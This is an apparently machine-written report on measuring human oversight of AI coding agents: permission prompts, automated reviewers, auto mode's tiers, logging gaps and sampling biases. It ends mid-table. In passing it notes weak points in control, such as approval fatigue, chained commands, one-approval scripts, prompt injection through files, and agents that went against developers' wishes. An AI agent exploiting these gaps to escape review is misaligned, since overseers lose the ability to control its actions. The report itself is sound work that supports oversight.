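# Measuring human oversight per agent action in deployed AI systems

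## What agents do and how people supervise them

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools. Besides replying with text as a chatbot does, it can run commands, edit files, search the web and send messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so much of what researchers know about supervising them comes from coding tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

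*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on why human oversight often fails, defines it as the ways in which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Agents are hard to oversee because they produce intermediate steps faster than a user can properly review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and adds that the load compounds as the number of agents grows.

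Agent activity can grow much faster than the attention people have to give. People therefore want a number for how much human attention each agent action receives, and want to know when that is too little, but no single number covers every form of supervision.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. A user types a message. The software adds it to a set of instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply for the user, which may report finished work or ask a question.

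The model only writes requests. A separate program executes them and can hold a request until a person decides whether to allow it.

In a small example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file.

1. The model requests a command that runs the tests. Three of them fail.
2. The model requests the contents of two files, the code and its tests.
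3. The model requests an edit to the code and then a second run of the tests. All three now pass.
4. The model writes a one-sentence report, and the loop ends.

The user sent one message and the agent made five tool calls. Each tool call is one agent action. The message and everything that follows until the agent stops make up one turn, and a run of turns with a shared conversation history is a session. Bolin and Anthropic's research reports use "turn" in this sense. Anthropic's developer documentation, however, uses the word for a single pass through the loop, so the same example would have four turns. Anyone comparing "per turn" figures from different sources has to check which meaning applies.

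The number of actions in a turn varies widely. Listing the files in a folder may take one or two actions, while restructuring part of a program can take dozens. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

### Where a person can step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the fullest account of how people supervise agents. The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for professional work at least once a week, and 12 did so daily. The researchers did not define oversight for them. They asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, then sorted the transcripts by recurring practice. They identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time and review afterwards.

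Twelve of the participants worked at the same company as the researchers, who acknowledge that the before-during-after questions shaped the categories. The study is good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how common they are among agent users in general.

Control in advance means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions about the project and called it their most important asset. Others kept the default settings, and one used an agent that a different team had set up. This work is awkward to measure because a person writes a rule once, and it may then constrain thousands of actions without further attention.

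During planning, the developer and agent agree on an approach before the agent writes the code. Participants split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, questioned the agent's design choices, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves when a draft plan repeatedly failed to capture what they meant. They did this so they would have less to review and fix later. They struggled most with judging how much detail the agent needed, because it could misread an instruction that any colleague would have understood.

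Claude Code has a plan mode in which, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent explores the project and proposes changes but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. When approving it, the user also chooses whether to approve each later edit individually or let the agent proceed under looser supervision. A single approval can therefore cover one edit or an hour of work.

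Approving single actions is the easiest form of oversight to count, though it is not among the four forms in the interview study. The software pauses before a tool call and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. If the user refuses, the model receives the rejection instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

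The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. Most never read the agent's reasoning as it appeared, and the few who looked at the activity log only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small. On production software, participants usually delegated work that took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Participants noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

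Anthropic's usage data suggest more active supervision, at least for Claude Code. Anthropic found that experienced users let more actions run without approval but also interrupted the agent more often, which it interprets as a shift from approving steps to monitoring and stepping in. Anthropic also counts the agent's own clarification requests as a form of oversight. When an agent stops to ask which of two designs the user prefers, the user makes a decision without having had to watch for the right moment to intervene.

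Participants in the interview study discussed reviewing an agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They read the diff (a display of every changed line), ran tests, or had a second model judge the result. How closely they reviewed depended heavily on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Participants had two complaints about careful review. Someone else's code takes longer to understand, and each correction means rereading everything, because the agent may have changed other places as well.

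Developers took shortcuts when reviewing agents' work. They treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A log of that session would show a complete line-by-line review, but only a test with known faults can establish whether such a review would catch a serious fault.

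### The permission settings

A setting largely determines how many of an agent's actions go to a person for review. Claude Code and Codex offer the same five basic choices under different names, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Users can combine several of them.

| Setting | What it does | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Pauses for a person's decision before most actions that could change something | Manual mode | "Untrusted" approval policy |
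| Allow by rule | Lets actions that match a written rule run; other rules block them or force a prompt | Allow, ask and deny rules | Rules for types of command |
| Sandbox | Runs commands in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network | Bash sandbox | "Workspace-write" mode |
| Automated reviewer | Has a second AI model allow or block actions in place of a person | Auto mode | Auto-review |
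| Skip permissions | Runs nearly everything with no prompt and no other reviewer | "Bypass permissions" mode | Full access |

A sandbox restricts what an agent's actions can reach, while an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Under Codex's default permissions, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval when it needs to go beyond it. When a person never sees an approval prompt, the agent may therefore be confined by a sandbox or may be running with no restrictions.

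Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users respond by skipping permissions altogether, and auto mode is meant as a safer alternative. It lets Claude Code read most files and make most edits inside the project without review, and sends most other actions to the reviewing model. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

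The engineering post and Anthropic's February 2026 study both describe Claude Code as asking for approval unless the user decides otherwise. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Auto mode also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user who changed no settings would therefore see fewer approval prompts and probably fewer questions than before. In data that span the change, a drop in either count may result from the new default rather than from any change in how careful users are.

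### From supervision to a ratio

An oversight ratio divides some measure of human attention by some measure of agent activity:

oversight ratio = human attention ÷ agent activity

In the auth.ts example, one user message over five actions gives 0.2 messages per action. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 real Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that each message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average works out to roughly 0.1 messages per action.

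The result depends heavily on what is counted in the numerator. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's automated reviewer with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions. With manual approval, 720 of them would have paused for a person. With the automated reviewer, three ended in a stop for user input. Measured in human decisions per action, oversight falls from 7.2% to 0.03%, though the agent is doing the same work. Neither figure includes the time someone spent setting the sandbox's boundary or reading the finished code, so a developer who checks every line at the end gets the same score as one who checks none.

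Adding prompts would raise the ratio, but it might not add scrutiny. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. The reviewer with five requests has time to read each one, but by the three-hundredth routine approval the other reviewer is tired, clicking by habit, and can miss a malicious request. Most people would nonetheless call the busier safeguard safer. Although this is only a thought experiment, it shows that reviewers' attention can fall as the number of approvals rises.

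A low ratio of messages to actions can also be a sign of competence. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, a message typically led to about five actions when its classifier rated the user a novice and 12 when it rated the user an expert, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. Anthropic also estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. They could direct the work while taking part in few of its steps, and a count of messages per action does not measure that direction.

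Visible behaviour is also an uncertain guide to how well people supervise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising a coding agent. They distinguish perceived oversight (how attentive people feel), behavioural oversight (what they can be seen doing) and effective oversight (whether they look closely when it matters and find the fault). Participants often felt confident while missing hidden defects. In preparatory interviews with 12 regular AI users, the researchers found no single behaviour that reliably marked good or poor supervision. A short message could come from an inattentive user or from one who had specified the task efficiently, and a long exchange could be little more than repeated demands to fix whatever had just failed. Because attentive and inattentive users leave similar traces in a log, a ratio built from messages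 or approvals needs a separate test of whether the person would have noticed something wrong.

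## Choosing what counts as one agent action

The ratios above divide human attention by tool calls. Dividing by turns or sessions is equally valid, and the result can differ a hundredfold. For example, a hypothetical software team runs 100 sessions in one week, containing 1,000 turns and 10,000 tool calls, and 1,000 of those calls trigger a permission prompt.

| Unit of activity | Calculation | Oversight ratio |
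|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1 prompts per tool call (10% prompt coverage) |
| Turn | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 | 1 prompt per turn |
| Session | 1,000 ÷ 100 | 10 prompts per session |

All three rows describe the same week. Nine in ten actions ran without a pause, even though ten prompts per session sounds like close supervision. The average of one prompt per turn would be the same if 50 turns had 20 prompts each and the other 950 had none.

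### What each unit reveals and hides

| Unit | What it is | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model step | One call to the model, with any tool calls it requests | Computing work and cost | How many actions the model requested at once |
| Tool call | One command, edit, web request or message | The points where software can pause for a person | How much a single call does |
| Turn | One user message and everything until the agent stops | How far the agent goes on one instruction | What happened along the way |
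| Session | A run of turns with a shared history | How much attention a stretch of work received | Whether that attention was spread out or bunched |
| Task | One piece of work that somebody wanted done | The total effort behind a result | Where one task ends and the next begins |
| Pull request | A proposed code change that a project can accept or reject | Whether people responded to the finished work | Corrections made elsewhere |
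| Outside effect | A change beyond the agent's workspace, such as an email sent | What reaches other people | The work and failed attempts behind it |

The tool call is the natural unit for questions about approval, because it is the smallest thing that the software can hold back while it asks a person. In ordinary coding work, counting model steps instead would give a similar total. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counted 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls in a week of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026. Other agents make several tool calls in one step. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a data set of agents developing scientific ideas, model messages that include tool calls have an average of 3.27 each. Counting steps would make those agents look less than a third as active as counting tool calls would.

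Sometimes the available data determine the unit. Anthropic studied individual tool calls on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. A random sample of calls over-represents agents that make many calls per job. If two agents do the same number of jobs, but one makes 100 calls per job and the other makes one, the first will supply about 100 times as many of the sampled calls.

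Pull requests are the easiest unit to study from outside, since public projects display them. *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 that coding agents wrote. But a single pull request can involve many agent actions and human edits. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by Copilot's cloud agent and found no human intervention in 58% of them. The median pull request in that group took 33 cycles of model reasoning and tool use. The study counted an intervention only when a developer posted a comment that sent the agent back to work. Developers made further code changes themselves in 38% of the group's accepted pull requests. Supervision can also extend across several pull requests. One developer assigned the same issue to Copilot several times, and the agent repeated the same naming mistake in each new attempt.

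An action's effects outside the system come closest to what other people care about, but logs seldom identify them. Anthropic had a model classify about a million API tool calls and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the data had gone through.

### The hard cases

Even with the tool call as the unit, somebody has to decide what to do with awkward entries in the log.

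An agent can put several commands into one call. For example, a single call can test a program, package it and upload it by joining the commands with &&, which runs each command only if the previous one succeeded. In auto mode, Anthropic treats the whole chain as one action, so that a harmless first command cannot disguise a dangerous later one. This makes sense for review, but it makes the count depend on how the model groups commands. Suppose each of the invented team's calls holds one command, and a new model starts packing the 9,000 unprompted commands two to a call. The week's total falls from 10,000 tool calls to 5,500, and prompt coverage rises from 10% to about 18%, even though the agent ran the same commands and people made the same decisions.

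A single script can also carry out many operations. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent checks whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. Looking up each employee separately takes 20 round trips to the model, but one script can run all the lookups. A script could send a thousand emails in the same way after a single approval. Evaluators should record one action and, separately, its thousand effects, because counting a thousand approved actions would overstate how many decisions the person made, and counting only one action would hide how many emails were sent. Approval should depend on what the script does. Auto mode's reviewer judges the contents of a script that the agent has written, as well as the short command that starts it.

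Many agents can delegate part of their work to a subagent, a second agent that reports back. A count based only on the main agent's log includes the delegation as one call and misses everything the subagent does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found subagent use in 48% of the Claude Code sessions it collected. The choice of unit also changes the result. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) reports 2,801 human prompts, 1,197 agent invocations and 16,522 "agent turns", or steps by an agent, in a single software project, which works out to about 0.4 invocations or six turns per prompt. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents that optimise low-level programs, offers the workable rule of counting a subagent's calls separately and attributing them to the parent session.

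Subagents can also distort the human side of the ratio. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a careless count would record it as human attention. Ordinary logs can cause similar errors. *Ask, Don't Equip* excluded tool results and automatic reminders, which the software files as user messages, before counting what people wrote. A count can also miss human input when a person writes to an agent that is still working. In the logs analysed in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the software delivers such a message together with the next tool result, so the step it affects looks as if a tool had started it.

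It is debatable whether read-only calls are actions, but they belong in the log, with a separate subtotal, because a file or web page can contain planted instructions that hijack the agent. Auto mode scans what the agent reads for this reason. The argument for leaving reads out is that nobody needs to approve every opened file. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something. Measured by downloads, which need not match actual calls, tools that change something grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In the SWE-chat data, dedicated reading and searching account for about 23% of tool calls, and many shell commands also only read. If 2,300 of the invented team's calls were reads or searches and none triggered a prompt, leaving them out would raise prompt coverage from 10% to 13%.

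Liu and colleagues found tool failures in 9% of turns, and these can set off loops of further attempts. If failed calls count as actions, an agent that struggles has a lower oversight ratio than one that succeeds at once. Dropping failures would be worse, because a supervisor wants to know about events such as a blocked attempt to delete a database. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code-checking tools, counts failed calls and uses identifiers to remove duplicate log entries. That rule needs checking before anyone applies it elsewhere, because some agents reuse identifiers for different calls. The IdeaTrail agents do this, and deduplication would delete 8,464 of their genuine calls, about 7% of the total.

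Some logged calls barely count as activity. Zhu and colleagues had full timings for 253,000 Codex calls, and about 61,000 of these used a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. The SWE-chat total includes 8,601 calls in which the agent asked the user a clarifying question. These should be counted with human oversight rather than with the activity that needs overseeing.

Finally, an agent can start without a user message. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) gathered 635,886 runs of cloud agents on GitHub. Failed automated workflows triggered 1.9% of them and security, quality or coverage alerts another 0.3%, together about 14,000 runs. A few began on a schedule. Such a run is a turn with zero human messages. Discarding it would remove the least supervised work from the count, and treating the trigger as a message would record human input that never occurred.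 Approval can also be impossible. When Claude Code runs without an interface and the automated reviewer has blocked too many actions, the software ends the run because there is nobody to ask for approval.

### One word, several meanings

Four large data sets give very different figures for tool calls per session, partly because their authors use the word differently.

| Data set | Name for one turn | Mean tool calls per turn | Name for one conversation | Mean tool calls per conversation |
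|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab (Zhu and colleagues) | Request | 10.8 | Session | 101 |
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues) | Turn | 7.6 | Session | 44 |
| SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues) | Prompt or turn | About 9 | Session | About 110 |
| AgentLogs (Richards and colleagues) | Session | About 45 | Task | About 78 |

The SWE-chat figures come from dividing 1,996,558 tool calls by about 229,000 prompts and by almost 18,000 sessions. AgentLogs has 28,487,431 tool calls in 635,886 sessions and 363,624 tasks. An AgentLogs session is one execution of the agent, which elsewhere would be a turn.

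Cloud agents in AgentLogs make 45 calls per turn, about four times TraceLab's 10.8. This is plausible because a cloud agent works alone until it opens or updates a pull request. Some of the difference is overhead, since 14% of the AgentLogs calls concern set-up and progress. Comparing sessions would wrongly suggest that cloud agents do less, because an AgentLogs session is a single turn of 45 calls, while a TraceLab session has 101 calls over several turns.

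The figures also change as a data set grows. An earlier release of *SWE-chat* had 355,000 tool calls and 63,000 prompts, or 5.6 calls per prompt, compared with about 9 in the later release. Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69% between the two releases, so the rise may partly reflect a different mix of products.

### Averages of a lopsided distribution

TraceLab's mean of 10.8 tool calls per turn is not typical of most turns, because a few very large turns pull it up. The median is 2. At least a quarter of turns have no tool calls, and one in a hundred has 113 or more.

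If half of all turns have at most two calls each, that half contributes at most one call to the average of 10.8, or about 9% of all activity. The busiest tenth have at least 30 calls each and account for more than a third. Someone who supervises the typical turn well could therefore miss most of what the agent does. The median is the better figure for the workload of a typical turn, but the mean is better for the total volume of actions that need oversight, because multiplying it by the number of turns gives the total.

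Combining oversight ratios across sessions involves a similar choice. Suppose 90 of the invented team's 100 sessions are short, with 20 tool calls and 10 prompts each. The other ten are long, with 820 calls and 10 prompts each. The totals are still 10,000 calls and 1,000 prompts.

- The ratio of totals is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%.
- The average of the sessions' own ratios is about 45%, because 90 sessions have a ratio of 50% and ten have a ratio of about 1.2%.

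The first figure weights all actions equally, and the second all sessions. If the concern is damage from unreviewed actions, the 45% figure is misleading because 82% of the actions took place in sessions where people saw almost nothing.

It is not always clear how a published average was calculated. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 7.6 tool calls per turn, but dividing their total calls by their total turns gives 8.1. Their percentiles for calls per turn include fractions, which suggests that Liu and colleagues averaged within each session first, though the two figures may also come from different samples.

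### Matching the unit to the question

A good rule is to divide each kind of human attention by the number of times it could have occurred. The software can ask permission before any tool call, so permission prompts are counted per tool call. A person interrupts a turn, so interruptions are measured as the share of turns that contain one. Review of finished code, including developers' own corrections, is counted per pull request, and confirmation before sending is counted per message sent. The total attention a result received is measured per task, even if the work ran through several sessions or pull requests.

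For the invented team, 10% of what the agent does must wait for a person. This differs from how often an instruction leads to at least one request for permission, which the team cannot work out from the weekly totals. It would have to count the turns that contained a prompt, and that number could be anywhere from a handful to all 1,000.

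## Where the data come from and whom they leave out

The hypothetical team can count its permission prompts only if it logs them. The companies that make agents have such logs for very large numbers of users but publish only summaries. Outside researchers work from smaller collections that developers chose to share or that are public on GitHub. Most of this evidence concerns programming, and none of it comes from a random sample of agent users.

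### Records held by the companies

Anthropic's February 2026 study combined two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where the company can follow a session from start to finish, time each turn and see when a user interrupts. Some of the study's comparisons use 500,000 interactive sessions. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on Anthropic's API, where thousands of customers run agents they designed. The API sample covers many more kinds of work, though software engineering still accounts for nearly half of it. Since Anthropic cannot link these calls into sessions, it had a Claude model read the instructions and conversation before each call and estimate whether a person took part.

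Privacy rules limit both sources. Anthropic's researchers cannot read the underlying conversations to check the model's labels, although they did test the labelling on internal data. When the model groups similar actions, the software discards any group with too few calls or customers. This protects customers but also hides unusual uses, which could include a dangerous deployment at a single company.

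Anthropic's later study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the sample is better for comparing people than for tracking how one person's habits change.

OpenAI's figures describe its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues sampled internal Codex sessions from March 2026 but do not give the sample's size, and they call their snapshot of 10,000 actions illustrative. They ran the automated reviewer on requests that users had already approved. This can show how often the reviewer blocks something a person would allow, but not how often it allows something a person would refuse. For dangerous actions they relied largely on artificial test cases, because internal traffic contains too few real ones. OpenAI also keeps its staff's Codex sessions inside a sandbox and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains. A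 company with different limits would see a different share of actions reach them.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that only a small share of the agent's actions need its automated reviewer, because sandboxes and lists of permitted commands already cover many others. A log of only the reviewer's decisions would therefore omit most of the agent's actions.

The largest data set by far is the GitHub Copilot telemetry that Liu and colleagues analysed. It covers 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the first week of June 2026, all from the United States. The software recorded when each call happened, how long it took, which tool the agent used and whether the call succeeded. The researchers collected no prompts, code or tool arguments, and they do not list permission decisions among the fields, so an approval rate cannot be calculated from these data.

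### Logs that outside researchers can read

SWE-chat covers developers who installed a logging tool from Entire.io, which saves each agent transcript alongside the resulting code and marks which lines a person wrote. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from just over 700 public projects. They describe these developers as early adopters who may not resemble other users. Richards and colleagues add that the method favours successful work, because developers must also commit the tool's records to their project.

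Baumann and colleagues calculated how much missing failures could inflate the average success score. A model gave the recorded sessions an average of 73 out of 100. If the data missed one session in five because the developer gave up, and each of those would have scored zero, the true average would be 59.

For TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues gathered 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, mostly during computer systems research, and describe the data as their own day-to-day use. That is about 100 sessions per person, so the habits of a few heavy users could shift every average. The released version leaves out what people typed and what the tools received and returned, keeping only the length of each text. Other researchers can therefore see when an agent acted but cannot judge whether a particular command was dangerous.

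Another tool, SpecStory, saves chats with coding agents as text files, which some developers publish with their code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched GitHub for these files and found 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They added 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574. Because the two studies share sessions, agreement between their results is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were separate. Early SpecStory files did not record which agent the developer was using, and this information is missing for 44% of the combined sessions.

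AgentLogs avoids the problem of relying on volunteers because GitHub displays its cloud agents' sessions on public projects, where Richards and colleagues could collect them. They kept failed sessions, but could not collect sessions from private projects or from agents on developers' own computers. Nearly 99% of the recorded runs used Copilot, and only about 2% of the 1.86 million projects they searched had used a cloud agent.

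Sohail and colleagues narrowed their Copilot data further, from 23,496 pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) to 7,581. They dropped pull requests that were still open, those that did not begin with an assigned issue, and those from before 5 August 2025. On that date GitHub changed Copilot to respond only to comments that mention it by name, which makes it much easier to tell comments to the agent from conversations between colleagues.

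Some agent use leaves no public sign. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looks for agents on GitHub through traces such as configuration files, branch names and patterns in the descriptions of code changes. Developers can switch off all of these traces, and those who do may supervise their agents differently from everyone else.

### What a log has to record

Each measure of oversight depends on particular fields, and a missing field usually cannot be reconstructed later.

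| Measure | What the log must record | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt coverage | Every tool call, and whether it paused for a person | Public data sets list calls but not pauses |
| Approval rate | Each decision, and whether a person, a rule or an automated reviewer made it | One label can cover both rules and reviewers |
| Use of each permission setting | The setting at the start and every later change | One value per session misses a switch halfway through |
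| Interruptions per turn | When a person stopped the agent, and where each turn begins and ends | The Copilot telemetry lists no interruptions |
| Unattended run length | The time of each human input and each stop, with the reason for the stop | Anthropic's API sample has no linked sessions |
| Time per decision | When the prompt appeared and when the person answered | Waiting can look like a slow tool |
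| Catch rate | Which actions were dangerous, and what the reviewer decided | Logs of real work rarely identify dangerous actions |
| Consequence weight | The full command and what it acted on | Privacy measures often remove this text |

An organisation that uses Claude Code can collect many of these fields itself. Anthropic's technical guide *Monitoring* explains how to export them to the organisation's own systems. The export records every permission decision and every change of permission setting, and it separates the time a user spends at the keyboard from the time the software spends working. An optional tracing feature measures how long each action waited for a decision. The export is off by default, and it leaves out the text of commands unless another setting is turned on.

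In the field for who decided, Claude Code writes "config" for any decision it makes without prompting the user. Such a decision may rest on a written rule, the current permission setting, an approval from earlier in the session or the use of a tool that is always safe, and the record does not show which. An analyst can therefore separate human decisions from automatic ones, but cannot tell whether the automatic ones followed a careful rule or a setting that allows everything.

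Even decisions labeled as human can be automatic. Suppose a user approves a command, chooses "don't ask again", and the agent then runs the command 50 more times. In an ordinary terminal session, the log records one human decision and 50 automatic ones. When another program runs Claude Code without the usual interface, the log records all 51 as the user's. Pooling the two kinds of session would therefore overstate human attention, especially in those run by another program, where people are least likely to be watching.

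Newer versions of Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, record the permission setting and an automated reviewer's verdict with each decision. According to Anthropic, decisions with a verdict still have "config" as their source, so an analyst who looks only at the source would count them together with decisions made by written rules. OpenAI's Codex separates the two. A March 2026 change to its code, gabec-openai's *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (2026), gave the reviewer its own label beside those for users and configured rules.

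According to Zhu and colleagues, the logs that agents save on a developer's computer contain messages, tool calls, results and the permission setting, with a timestamp for every event, but no separate record of permission decisions. For Claude Code, they had to calculate a tool's running time as the time between the call and the result. If a command waited ten minutes for approval and then ran for two seconds, this method could give a running time of about ten minutes.

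Counts of agent actions can also miss the ones people refused. Claude Code's export records a result only for actions that ran, so a count of results leaves out every action a person blocked. The analyst has to count decisions instead and match them to results by their shared identifier.

### How the samples distort the averages

Rapid growth in the number of users can change an average even when nobody changes their behaviour. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose established users let the agent run without approval in 40% of their sessions, and an equal number of newcomers do so in 20%. If both groups are equally active, the overall figure falls from 40% to 30%, and users appear to have become more cautious.

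Anthropic's comparison of users by experience includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. They may have worked differently from the start, so a difference between them and users with ten sessions may reflect who kept using the product as well as what they learned.

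Long workflows are over-represented in a sample of individual calls. An analyst who knows which calls belong to the same session can correct for this by weighting each call by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of calls in its session, so that every session counts equally. In Anthropic's API data *n* is unknown, so analysts can use the sample to describe the volume of agent activity but not the typical deployment.

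A lot of human review happens outside the logs. An agent on Anthropic's API may appear to act alone while the customer's staff check its work before anyone uses it. Tang and colleagues could identify a problem only when the developer objected in the chat, so their data leave out developers who discarded or fixed the code without comment. SWE-chat's line-by-line record captures such fixes, but not cases where someone read the code carefully and changed nothing.

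Anthropic cannot distinguish real use from safety tests in its API sample, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. Such tests would make dangerous actions look more common than they are in real use. If the tests also ran unattended, they would make human involvement look rarer than it is.

Labelling errors may push the estimate of human involvement the other way. When Anthropic checked its model's labels by hand, the label "no human involved" was nearly always right, but the model sometimes reported a person where there was none. One reason is that a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent, for example when the agent's job is to moderate their message. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. If *h* is the true share of calls with a person involved, and the model wrongly reports a person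 in a share *f* of the remaining calls, the published share will be roughly

published share = *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

If, for example, *h* were 60% and *f* were 20%, the published share would be 68%. Anyone who knows *f* can calculate the true figure from the published one, which is a good reason to publish a labeller's error rates along with its results.

Tang and colleagues do publish how often their model agreed with experts, and the rates vary widely by question. The model first flagged 29,896 cases in which an agent had apparently gone against a developer's wishes, then rejected almost half of them in a second pass. On a sample of 100 cases, it matched the experts' agreed answer 96% of the time on whether the log showed the problem being resolved, but only 64% on how serious the damage was. The two experts had agreed on seriousness in only 71% of cases, so a better model might not help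 much. The researchers also shortened long agent messages to fit the model's input, so the model saw the least of each step in the longest sessions.

Repeating the labelling is an easy way to check it. Cursor runs the same test case through its automated reviewer several times and treats mixed answers, such as six "allow" and four "block", as a sign that the instructions are unclear. The same method would work for a model that labels logs, although it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

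Finally, changes in the software that keeps the records can distort the data. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in AgentLogs were requests for code review, a type that is rare at any other time. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions, so a chart of daily sessions shows a surge that probably never happened. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user, but it now records them as "config". The measured approval rate could therefore rise after the update even if people's decisions did not change.

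## Counting actions approved by a person, a rule or another model

A log that records whether a person, a rule or another model decided each action shows both how often the software asks a person for approval and how often that person approves. Four measures cover these two rates and the actions nobody is asked about.

| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt coverage | Actions that paused for a person's decision | All actions |
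| Approval rate | Permission prompts that people accepted | All permission prompts |
| Auto-approval share | Actions that ran without asking a person, because of a setting, a rule or an automated reviewer | All actions |
| Permission-skipping share | Sessions in a permission-skipping mode | All sessions |

The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that people accept, which is easy to confuse with the share of all actions that they approve. The invented team's agent takes 10,000 actions and requests permission for 1,000 of them. If people accept 970 of those prompts, the approval rate is 97%, but they have approved only 9.7% of the agent's actions.

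Prompt coverage and the auto-approval share may not add up to 100%, because rules and automated reviewers also block some actions without asking anyone. Permission skipping is a setting, so it is easiest to count per session. An analyst interested in unreviewed actions should also count the actions that ran while it was on.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in March 2026 with three tiers. The system checks each action against the tiers in order and stops at the first one that settles it.

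1. A built-in list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches. The user's own rules also apply at this point.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and reasons at length only about the actions that this first check flags.

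The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. Without this information, if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer in Codex does see relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates.

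By late November 2026, auto mode referred actions to a person in several cases, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A user can write an "ask" rule, for example for every command that publishes code, and the software will then show a prompt even in auto mode. It also prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project's folders. Repeated blocks still return an interactive session to manual prompts. In a run with nobody at the interface, the software now refuses the action and lets the agent continue instead of ending the run.

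Suppose the invented team switches to auto mode and its agent makes another 10,000 calls.

| What decided | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in list of read-only tools | 2,300 | Ran |
| The team's own allow rules | 700 | Ran |
| Built-in rule for edits inside the project | 3,000 | Ran |
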